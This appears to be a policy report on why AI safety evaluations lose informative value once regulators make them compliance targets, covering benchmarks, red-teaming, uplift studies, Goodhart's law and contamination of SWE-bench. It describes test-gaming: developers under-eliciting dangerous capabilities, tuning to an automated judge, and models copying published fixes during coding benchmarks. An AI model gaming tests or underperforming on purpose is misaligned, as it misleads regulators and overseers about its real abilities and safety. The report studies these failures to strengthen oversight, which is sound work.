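# Which kinds of AI evaluation lose their value fastest once developers must pass them

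## Four kinds of AI test and how a test becomes a requirement

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For years developers ran evaluations mostly for their own purposes, but governments have begun to require them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess the risks those models pose, and other jurisdictions have since adopted their own rules.

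A developer who must pass a test has a reason to prepare for it, and some of that preparation raises the score without improving the property the test is meant to measure. The result then loses informational value, meaning that it should do less to change a reader's estimate of that property (for example, how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon). Some kinds of test probably lose this value much faster than others, and this report is about which ones.

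Rules change slowly, so a regulator needs some idea of how quickly a test will lose its value before writing it into a rule. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of an EU code of practice that covers the most advanced models, recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks because the system has changed. Tuning toward the test reduces its value further. If a test loses its value six months after a rule names it, and the rule is reviewed every two years, developers will keep paying for the test for another year and a half, and the regulator will keep receiving passes that look the same from the outside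 as the earlier ones.

### The four kinds

The EU chapter lists question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies together as examples of suitable methods, though they are very different.

A **fixed-item test** uses the same questions and scoring each time, and the developer can read both. Most benchmarks, the standard task sets on which developers compare models, are fixed-item tests. One example is the practice version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, outside suppliers wrote the prompts. The English practice set has 12,000 of them, which imitate hazardous requests in twelve categories. MLCommons calls this set public, but at first put only a tenth of it online under an open licence and offered the rest on request. A group of AI models trained as judges assesses the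 tested model's answers against written guidelines, and the raw result is the percentage judged to break them.

The suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and another 12,000 make up AILuminate's Official Test. This is a **held-out test set**, meaning questions that are used only for scoring and that the developer never receives. MLCommons runs the test and keeps it private so that nobody can train a model on the exact prompts. It grades a model by comparing its violation rate with that of a reference system. A model with more than three times as many violations as the reference gets a "Poor", and one with between half and one and a half times as many gets a "Good". "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 prompts. MLCommons designed the practice and hidden sets to be statistically equivalent, so a developer who has the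 first knows a great deal about the second.

A **rotating test set** addresses the same worry by replacing the questions on a schedule, as an examination board does with each summer's paper. The organiser can publish the old questions afterwards. Hidden and rotating sets count here as one kind because both depend on the developer not knowing the next questions.

In **red-teaming**, people with relevant expertise search freely for ways to make a system fail, without a fixed list of questions. Suppose a developer gives six chemists access to an unreleased model for two weeks. They write their own prompts and choose what to try next based on the answers, so even they don't know in advance everything they will ask. They judge for themselves which answers are dangerous, and at the end they hand over a list of, say, nine failures with the conversations that led to them.

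When a red team finds nine failures, nobody can tell how many it missed. The list may be short because the model is robust or because the team was small and hurried. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with over 100 contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. Companies also use the term "red teaming" for automated attacks. An automated attack that works through a set list of known tricks is closer to a fixed-item test and shares its weaknesses.

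A **human uplift study** is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. For example, researchers might recruit 100 biology students, give half of them a search engine and the other half a search engine plus the model, and set everyone the same laboratory planning task. The researchers write the task, the students first see it on the day, and examiners mark the plans without knowing who had the model. If 20 of the 50 students with the model succeed and 12 of the 50 without it do, the difference is 16 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 18 points, so the researchers could not rule out that the model made no difference.

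Uplift studies are slow and noisy, but they come closest to measuring what many safety rules are about. To illustrate company safety commitments, Bengio and colleagues use the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A question set can show that the model knows the relevant facts, but whether a novice can use them also depends on the novice.

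### Where a developer can tune

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights in stages, and at each stage they can adjust them to improve the model's results on a test.

In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer is unlikely to repeat that for one test, but it does choose the training data. Test questions can end up in that data, by accident or deliberately. A developer can also remove dangerous material, such as texts on making pathogens more infectious. The model then scores lower on a hazard test because it knows less,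 which a regulator would presumably welcome.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it costs far less than the initial training. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by a stronger model. By that measure, a practice set of 12,000 prompts is plenty.

In reinforcement learning the model produces answers, and the developer rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones, using human raters or an automatic check. Here training can come very close to the test. MLCommons built AILuminate's judge out of openly available evaluator models, which it then fine-tuned. A developer could take similar open models and reward whatever they approve of. The model would learn to satisfy the judge, and how far that also made it safer would depend on how good the judge was. (This is a possibility that follows from the design,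 and no evidence that anybody has done it.)

Finally, developers can add filters at deployment, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. A filter can turn a failing score into a passing one without changing the model's weights. That may be a fair result for a company's own chatbot, since the filter is also in place when people use it. But a regulator learns very little from the passing score if anyone can download the weights, because whoever downloads them can run the model without the filter.

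According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training, the work that follows pretraining, and running tests until the results meet their specifications. A test that matters to the developer therefore shapes the model long before a regulator sees a result. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI oversight in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and claims that models learn from an evaluation while it is still running. That seems too strong as a general description. In the process that Bengio and colleagues describe, the weights change when a developer trains the model, so test results must first be fed back into training. A company can automate that step so that no person has to decide each time. The EU chapter seems to address this feedback, since companies that sign it promise not to train on independent outside evaluators' test runs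 without those evaluators' permission.

A developer can also change how the test is run instead of changing the model. On a test for dangerous abilities, a low score suits the developer, and weak prompts, few attempts or missing tools will all produce one. Specialists call this under-elicitation. The EU chapter lists it among the uncertainties for which a company must leave a safety margin.

### From a score to a compliance target

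A compliance target is a test result that a law, a standard or a binding commitment requires a developer to reach or report. A full compliance target has a pass mark, a penalty for missing it, and a set date for retesting. A leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, has none of these, which changes who is under pressure and when.

On a leaderboard, every extra point may win a place, so developers always have a reason to raise their scores, and that incentive is probably strongest near the top. A pass mark gives no reward for scoring above it, so a developer comfortably over the mark can stop. One that falls two points short has a strong reason to gain them, and the easiest way to do so may have nothing to do with safety. Scores will probably bunch just above the mark, and a regulator can look for that pattern.

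The penalties differ as well. A developer with a poor rank loses attention and perhaps customers. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes how AI companies use evaluations as marketing, and a company that dislikes one ranking can advertise its place in another. Missing a compliance target can keep the product off the market. Under the EU chapter, a company goes ahead with a model only if it has determined, partly from test results, that the risks are acceptable.

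A developer that must repeat a test before each release, or once a year, knows when it has to be ready and can use what it learned in the previous round. Rotating the questions would help little if next year's closely resembled this year's.

Few AI tests have all of these features yet, and results tend to gain force indirectly. The EU code is voluntary, but the European Commission presents it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them regardless. The code also leaves each company to define its own risk tiers, so the developer helps set the pass mark.

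Other targets begin as company policy. Bengio and colleagues report that xAI's risk management framework sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. xAI thus set itself a fixed-item test with a pass mark. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish such frameworks and follow them, or face civil penalties. Where the law applies, benchmark scores in a company's framework become compliance targets, even if nobody chose the benchmarks with that use in mind.

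Abdu and Jacobs argue that policymakers also talk about AI evaluations as if they were technical standards. They use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a technical standard, which is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process that experts develop and a recognised professional body typically approves. They say AI evaluations haven't gone through any such process, and that the companies which build and sell AI play a key part in designing them. If they are right, developers will have already tuned some tests before those tests become law.

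### Goodhart's law and the evidence from leaderboards

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, he observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. For instance, a central bank may notice that the money supply and prices rise together. When it tries to hold prices down by steering the money supply, banks and borrowers adjust, and the two may stop moving together. Goodhart (2006) restated the law in the same words to examine the European Central Bank's strategy.

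The popular wording of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Strathern (1997). She wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For AI tests, this means that a score tends to become a less reliable guide once developers benefit from getting a particular score.

Goodhart wrote "tend to" and gave no rate of decay. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology treats the decay of every metric under enough pressure as inevitable and proposes that every major evaluation framework carry an expiry date. That may be right, but a regulator can't set the date without knowing how fast a test decays. Goodhart's law applies equally to a test that lasts eight years, which is worth writing into a rule, and one that lasts eight months, which may not be.

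Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the new legal requirements were too recent for anyone to assess in detail how they affect risk management or actual risks. Evidence on how fast tests lose their value therefore has to come from elsewhere, and for AI most of it comes from leaderboards and the public benchmarks behind them. In these cases developers were rewarded with reputation and the sales that follow from it, and no regulator required the results. According to the essay, for example, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of the training data had inadvertently included several standard benchmarks, and gains on such benchmarks then became harder to interpret.

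Applying the leaderboard evidence to legal requirements is therefore an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction. A test may lose its value faster under legal pressure, because market access is worth more than a rank and the developer cannot opt out. It may also lose its value more slowly, because a pass mark is easier to reach than first place, and a company that would quietly train on benchmark questions for a ranking may hesitate if an inspector can request its training records and a false statement brings a fine. Leaderboards do show fairly well how a developer can tune toward a test, since the methods are the same whoever reads the score. Car emissions tests and school examinations provide a much longer record of how quickly tests lose their value under real penalties, though diesel engines and classrooms are not much like language models.

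## What it means for a test to lose information

Tuning models to a test can make it useless for ranking them but leave it usable with a pass mark, or the reverse. This is another reason to be careful when applying evidence from leaderboards to compliance targets.

### Level, ranking and pass mark

Suppose a model refuses 87% of the hazardous requests on a test. A reader can take that score as a level, an estimate that the model would refuse about 87% of similar requests elsewhere. The score also ranks the model above one that refused 82%. If the pass mark is 85%, the model passes.

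Suppose every developer tunes toward the test and gains ten points, while the models behave as before everywhere else. Every score is now ten points too high, but the ranking hasn't changed. Models that would have scored between 75% and 85% now pass the 85% mark without having become safer. Tuning can also make the ranking less informative while the pass mark stays useful. If it shuffles the models that score between 92% and 98%, their order means little, but the 85% mark still separates them from the models at 60%.

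Researchers who check benchmarks mostly look at score levels and model rankings, and sometimes both change little. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares scores on a benchmark's public and held-out tasks. About 94% of model pairs were in the same order on both sets (a Kendall's τ of 0.88). Scores differed by 2.7 points on average, so a model two points above a pass mark on one set might have failed on the other.

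In other cases, the ranking of models remains more reliable than their scores. When developers choose among versions of a model by their results on the same test, scores rise through adaptive overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measures this by choosing training settings once by results on separate validation data and once by results on the test itself. Choosing on the test raised scores slightly but consistently. The ranking of models stayed the same on three datasets, and on two others a single pair of adjacent models swapped places. The gain was small because both methods tended to pick the same settings. However, this was an ordinary search over settings, and a developer who retrains a model for a test can do far more to raise its score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark.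 Its scores are a poor guide to error rates on other images, but models that do better on it also tend to do better on other image benchmarks.

A test's ranking of models can also fail to carry over to other tasks. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) describes a contest in which teams fine-tuned language models and the organisers scored them on open and hidden tasks. The correlation between the two scores was −0.08 in one track and 0.18 in the other, so results on the open tasks barely predicted results on the hidden ones. The organisers couldn't tell whether the teams had overfitted to the open tasks or the hidden tasks required different skills.

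Stable rankings, which defenders of benchmarks often point to, are useful for following progress in the field. They help a regulator much less, because a pass mark depends on the actual scores near the mark. A regulator could instead grade each model against a reference system, as MLCommons does, but the comparison stays fair only if the reference gains as much from tuning as the tested models do, and an old reference system that nobody retrains gains nothing.

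### What a pass is worth

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 300 are unsafe. Safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time, so 665 safe models and 60 unsafe ones pass. A regulator who knows only that a model has passed can put the chance that it is unsafe at 60 in 725, or 8%. That is well below the 30% the regulator started with. (The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.)

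Developers then tune their models to pass the test. Safe models now pass 98% of the time and unsafe ones 80% of the time, but 300 models are still unsafe.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 665 | 686 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 60 | 240 |
| Safe models that fail | 35 | 14 |
| Unsafe models that fail | 240 | 60 |
| Chance that a passing model is unsafe | 8% | 26% |
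| Chance that a failing model is unsafe | 87% | 81% |
| Average information in a result | 0.43 bits | 0.07 bits |

After tuning, a model that passes has a 26% chance of being unsafe, close to the 30% that the regulator would have assumed without any test. The last row measures the same loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Here a perfect test would supply only 0.88 bits, because the regulator already knows that most models are safe. The test supplied about half of that before tuning and less than a tenth afterward.

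Almost all the lost information is about models that pass. Tuning moved 180 unsafe models from the failing group to the passing group, where they now make up a large share. The failing group still consists mostly of unsafe models, so a regulator who blocks a failing model will usually be right. But few models now fail, and the test catches only 60 of the 300 unsafe models, down from 240.

A fail remains informative partly because the developers of safe models in this example also tuned them. If they hadn't, and safe models still passed 95% of the time, only 63% of failing models would be unsafe. A pass would still be less informative than a fail, but the regulator would block many more safe models by mistake.

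Tests for dangerous abilities have the same asymmetry, except that a low score is a pass. A capable model can score low if testers fail to elicit its full ability, but a high score is much harder to get by accident, so a model that solves difficult weapons-related problems very probably has the ability.

### Saturation and real improvement

A test can also stop being useful without anyone gaming it. It is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal model of how benchmarks lose their usefulness, which distinguishes saturation from contamination, where test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test. The paper treats each question's power to separate models as the product of two factors. The first is highest when the question's difficulty matches the ability of the best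 current models, and falls when the question is much too easy or much too hard. The second falls as developers or their models become familiar with the question.

Suppose both factors run from 0 to 1. A question of ideal difficulty that has leaked badly might score 1 for difficulty and 0.2 for secrecy, while a secret question that has become too easy might score 0.2 for difficulty and 1 for secrecy. Multiplying the factors gives 0.2 in each case, so the two questions are equally poor at separating models. The leaked question needs replacing with a new one of the same difficulty, and the easy question with a harder one.

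Saturation mainly harms rankings. If every model refuses 99% of hazardous requests, and would do the same with new requests, the test can't show which model is best, although each pass is still correct.

Real improvement is harder to distinguish from tuning. In another scenario, developers start with the same 1,000 untuned models, ignore the test, and make real progress, leaving only 30 models unsafe. The test's error rates are the same as at the start. About 93% of models pass, the same as after tuning, but a passing model has less than a 1% chance of being unsafe, compared with 26% after tuning. A regulator who sees the pass rate rise from 73% to 93% can't tell whether developers made their models safer or tuned them to the test.

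Counting bits doesn't distinguish real progress from tuning either. With only 30 unsafe models left, a result carries about 0.08 bits, almost as little as after tuning, because there isn't much left to find out. Comparing how often unsafe and safe models pass is more helpful, since a test that both pass at the same rate is worthless. At the start, unsafe models passed at about a fifth of the rate of safe ones. Real progress doesn't change that ratio, while tuning raised it to about four fifths.

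To estimate the ratio, somebody has to find out by other means which models are unsafe, and the developer's own training records aren't enough. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes what happens when fine-tuning data overlap with a benchmark. The usual measures of training error and the benchmark score both improve, and the training run looks normal, just as it would if the model had really become better. Detecting the overlap requires an outside measurement, such as withheld variants of the questions, new questions written after the training data were collected, or statistical checks for whether a model has seen a particular text.

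A test can lose information even when training on it improves the property it measures. Suppose a model refuses 70% of hazardous requests. After its developer trains it on a refusal test, it refuses 95% of the requests on the test and 85% of requests written by people who had never seen the test. Only 15 of the 25 points it gained on the test reflect safer behavior, so its score is ten points too high. The model deserves to pass if the pass mark is 80%, but not if it is 90%. The regulator's concern is how far the score overstates the property.

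New questions that copy the old format and topics will expose memorised answers but may miss training on the test task, which means training on material that resembles a test without containing its questions. Some of the new questions in a refusal test should also be harmless, because otherwise a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score without showing that it can tell dangerous requests from safe ones.

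### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure and a goal diverge. In its basic set-up, a regulator can't observe the goal it cares about, so it uses a measure and accepts everything that scores above a threshold, which is effectively a pass mark.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, because selecting high scores selects partly for quality and partly for luck. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all of which would refuse 90% of hazardous requests in the long run, and tests each on 400 questions. The highest-scoring version will typically score about 93%. The extra three points are luck, so if the developer submits that version, they will probably disappear on a new set of questions. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but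 it is often small, and a longer test reduces it. With 12,000 questions, the highest-scoring version would gain only about half a point.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores move outside the range in which people first observed their relationship to the quality being tested. Among ordinary models, a higher refusal rate may go along with better judgement about which requests are dangerous. A developer who pushes the rate to 99.9% may do so by making the model refuse anything that mentions poison. The model then refuses to help a worried parent but still helps somebody who describes the same chemical in other words. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance where such a relationship will break down. They are writing about training objectives, but a regulator choosing a very high pass mark has much the same problem.

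In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a test score and what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Differences in those skills partly explained why pupils' scores on two different tests were correlated, so the training weakens the correlation. An AI regulator could have a similar effect by giving developers practice questions, because models could become familiar with the test format without gaining the general ability that used to accompany it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model's lead over another may reflect more exposure to the test task rather than better performance. One proposed correction is to give every model the same practice before testing, but the result then depends on the practice material,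 which is sometimes poor. For example, the training data supplied with MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, focus on reading comprehension.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party whose aims differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the (possibly invented) story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A developer that wants to sell its model can similarly train on whatever raises the score. Arena is a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), training on Arena data raised Arena-specific scores but had little or no effect on MMLU results.

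Requiring developers to pass a test mostly adds to the adversarial kind of information loss. Noise affects an honest developer as much as a dishonest one, and a regulator can estimate it from the length of the test. A developer with something to gain can also exploit the other three mechanisms, for example by testing hundreds of versions to find one that scores well by chance. It can keep trying after each failure, so the damage may grow with each round.

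### Stakes and manipulable signals

Economists have studied the same problem with credit scores and exams. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of a consumer who spreads spending over several credit cards. This uses a smaller share of each card's limit and raises the consumer's credit score, but the consumer is no less likely to default.

Frankel and Kartik model such a signal in *Muddled Information* (2019). People in the model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push the visible result upward. When the stakes rise, or the result becomes easier to manipulate, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

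The reason is clearest in the simple equation that Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use for a related model:

x = η + mβγ

For an AI test, x is the score that the regulator sees and η (eta) is the score the model would get without tuning. γ (gamma) is the developer's ability to game the test, β (beta) is how strongly the regulator's decision depends on the score, and m is how easy the test is to manipulate. The regulator wants to know η but sees only x, which is the sum of η and the effect of tuning.

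A test loses information when developers gain different amounts from tuning and the regulator doesn't know how much each one gained. If every developer gained exactly ten points, the regulator could subtract ten from each score and lose nothing. Suppose untuned scores vary across developers with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, and gains from tuning vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. Then 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between models. If the standard deviation of the gains doubles to 10, the share drops to 50%, and at 20 it drops to 20%.

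*Muddled Information* also shows that letting more observers see people's actions can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. An AI company's internal test may work well while only its engineers look at the score. If a law then adopts the test, and insurers and large customers start asking for the result, the score may become less useful to everyone, including the engineers.

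Higher stakes don't always make a test less informative. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a standard signalling model, an observer can still work out everyone's quality from their scores. The model assumes that people differ only in the quality being tested, and that better people find a high score easier to reach. Something similar would hold for AI if safe models were reliably the easiest to tune to the test. The test loses information when a developer can be good at tuning without being good at safety.

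Frankel and Kartik's remedy is to make decisions depend less on the score than the data seem to justify. In one illustration, a decision-maker who keeps updating the rule as people adapt settles on giving the score a weight of 0.7, but 0.6 would work better. At 0.6 people manipulate less and the data improve, so a fresh analysis would give a weight of 0.75, which the decision-maker has to resist adopting. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, and it assumes that decisions change smoothly with the score, whereas with a pass mark a single point can decide the outcome. A regulator could reduce this effect by treating a pass as one piece of evidence among several, although developers may then complain that they don't know what they have to do.

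The model also treats all manipulation as wasted effort. In later slides, Frankel and Kartik (2020, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*) note that the advice reverses if the decision-maker wants to find people with high gaming ability. This can apply to AI, as with the developer whose refusal training also made its AI model safer.

*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found that a Brazilian national exam predicted success at university better when its stakes were higher. The exam, the ENEM, was first used to compare schools. Federal universities began to adopt it for admissions in 2009, some at once and others years later, so similar students took the same exam with very different stakes. Where the stakes were higher, the score gap between private and public school students widened by roughly 10%, but the correlations between scores and later success at university, such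 as graduation, also rose by roughly 10 to 30%. Private school students improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve more in the skills that best predicted success at university. Preparation had apparently taught them something useful, or shown who was able and willing to learn.

Refusal training might work like that if broad safety work were the easiest way to pass. But I would not rely on it for a pass mark, because a correlation can rise while every score is too high.

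Students who prepare for months also have to learn material they will need at university, while a developer can fine-tune a model on a narrow set of examples fairly quickly.

### Effort moves toward the measured task

A test score can be accurate but misleading if the developer neglects whatever the test leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how workers divide their effort among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested in standardised exams.

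Holmstrom and Milgrom show how strong the effect can be with the example of a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's care, and the job is worthless without any care. The contractor has limited attention and doesn't mind which task gets it, so with a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, means an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so all the attention goes to speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the homeowner could measure speed.

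The result depends on the two tasks competing for attention. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive. For example, to pass a refusal test, an AI company might build a program that detects dangerous requests, and then also use it to look for misuse after release. But it might instead move three of its five misuse investigators to work on the refusal test. The refusal score could then rise, and be accurate, while the company's product became more dangerous overall. New refusal questions would not reveal the problem, because the model does refuse more often.

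A regulator can require developers to report a test result without setting a pass mark, much as an employer can pay a fixed wage instead of rewarding measured output. This weakens the incentive to assign staff to the test, but it also puts less pressure on developers who would otherwise do very little. The case for it is therefore strongest when the test covers only a small part of what the regulator cares about.

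### Five questions to ask of a test

These mechanisms suggest five questions for comparing fixed-item tests, hidden and rotating sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies.

1. Can the developer see the questions? A developer who has them can train on them directly. Secrecy also has to start early enough. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that any test set that exists before training begins is potentially exposed, and proposes keeping tasks sealed until developers have submitted their final models.

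2. How cheap is one tuning attempt? In Frankel and Kartik's equation, a test that is easier to manipulate has the same effect as higher stakes. Cheap attempts also let a developer try many versions and submit the luckiest one. If an attempt takes an afternoon, a developer can make dozens before a deadline, but if it requires recruiting 100 volunteers, it may manage one or two.

3. How much feedback does an attempt return? A developer who sees a grade for each of 12,000 answers knows exactly where to train. One who hears only "pass" or "fail" learns far less from each attempt and needs more of them, though even a bare verdict helps if the developer can ask for it often enough.

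4. Does tuning toward the test also improve the property? If it reliably does, visible questions and cheap attempts do much less harm, as the Brazilian exam suggests. The answer should come from new questions and from some check on the work that the test doesn't cover.

5. Does the result expire on its own? A developer may update the model a month after the test, or the whole field may advance until the questions are too easy. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a fixed set of questions loses its power to separate models as their abilities grow, even if nobody tunes toward it. A regulator can see this kind of ageing more easily than tuning, from a new version number or a column of near-perfect scores, and can order a new test.

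## Fixed public question sets

Fixed public question sets are the easiest kind of evaluation to tune toward, because developers can read every question and rerun the test as often as they like. Nearly all the evidence on how they do this comes from leaderboards and public benchmarks, not from tests required by law.

### Four ways to raise the score

Test questions can enter a model's pretraining data by accident. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A developer who blocks the original file may still collect the copies. A model can also learn the questions indirectly if its developer trains it on the answers of another model that has seen them. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that when researchers wrote new questions in 2024 to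 match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of some popular model families was up to 13% lower on the new questions. Those models are old, but developers still collect training data from the web.

Many developers try to keep test questions out of training data with filters that look for matching text. A filter might discard any document that shares a run of 13 words with a test question. Suppose the test asks which household chemicals produce a toxic gas when mixed in a closed room, and a forum user asks which cleaning products they shouldn't combine if the window is stuck, because of the fumes. The two questions have the same answer but share no run of 13 words, so the filter keeps the forum post. A dishonest developer could paraphrase a whole test on purpose, but forum users and programs that rewrite web pages into training text also paraphrase questions unintentionally.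 A filter that finds no matches therefore doesn't prove that the data are free of test material.

A developer can also fine-tune a model on thousands of generated questions that resemble the test questions, without using the test questions themselves. This is called training on the test task. It is usually deliberate, but not necessarily meant to mislead. A company that wants its model to fix software bugs will collect bug-fixing problems, and popular benchmarks are an obvious guide to what those should look like.

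Finally, a developer can tune a deployment filter to the questions. If a model gives bad answers to 300 of the 12,000 prompts in a public safety test, engineers can add rules to the filter until it blocks all 300. The violation rate on the test then drops from 2.5% to zero, but on new prompts it might still be 2.3%. This is normally deliberate, since somebody has to look at the failures and write the rules, but the engineers may sincerely think they are fixing bugs.

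A law that forbids deliberate training on test questions would therefore miss much of the problem. It would also be hard to enforce, because finding test questions in the training data doesn't show whether the developer included them deliberately.

### A small model that memorised its test

In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) measured the effect of contamination by deliberately introducing it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with half a billion weights, until it had memorised 200 science questions from the SciQ dataset. Then they tested it on those questions and on 100 fresh ones of the same kind. They compared it with GPT-4o mini, a stronger OpenAI model that they had not trained on the questions, though OpenAI may have, since SciQ is public.

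| Model | 200 public questions | 100 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before the training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after the training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model beats GPT-4o mini by 15.5 points on the public questions but trails it by 7 points on the fresh ones. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80%, the small model would have easily passed the public set and failed the fresh one.

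The training raised the small model's score on the public questions by 37.5 points, and 21 of those points carried over to questions it wasn't trained on. Apartsin and Aperstein attribute about 16 points to pure memorisation. The small model may have learned some science from the 200 questions, or only how SciQ questions tend to work, but the experiment can't show which.

The evidence is stronger for the inflated score than for the reversed order. With only 100 fresh questions, the margin of error on the 7-point difference between the two models is roughly 12 points, so they may be equally good. Apartsin and Aperstein also tried just one small model and one set of questions, and they had a reason to look for this result, because they were presenting a tool that generates fresh tests. They trained their model on the questions until it had memorized them all, whereas a question that leaks into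 pretraining data by accident may appear only a few times among trillions of words. The effect of ordinary contamination is therefore probably milder than in this experiment.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Something similar happened to the coding benchmarks that AI companies care about most, with much more money at stake. SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a reported bug from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. The change must then pass automatic checks that the model can't see, although its developer can. OpenAI found that many checks were unfair. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

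Developers soon quoted their scores on the benchmark with every major release. OpenAI says it also tracks this kind of ability as part of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so the results could affect safety decisions as well as marketing.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's engineers had examined 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts. They judged 59.4% of these faulty, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Most of the faulty problems had checks for something the task description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. A model that solved every problem except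 the faulty ones would score about 84%.

Some models did suspiciously well on problems like these. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on this test, about as much as the whole six-month rise. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem and test what they could reproduce from training. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number. OpenAI didn't publish a count of these cases, so nobody can calculate how many points they account for.

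OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose makers had tried to prevent contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. Scale expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. The tasks were also harder, with top models scoring about 23%, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

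The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending the test, OpenAI withdrew its support in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents under human supervision had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task had found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about another audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

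The licences also did not stop models from looking up answers during the test. Researchers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and competing models, examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the model had taken the published fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of them. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions this way. Scale also changed the data in a newer benchmark, *SWE Atlas*, in July 2026 after the latest models began searching for the fixes.

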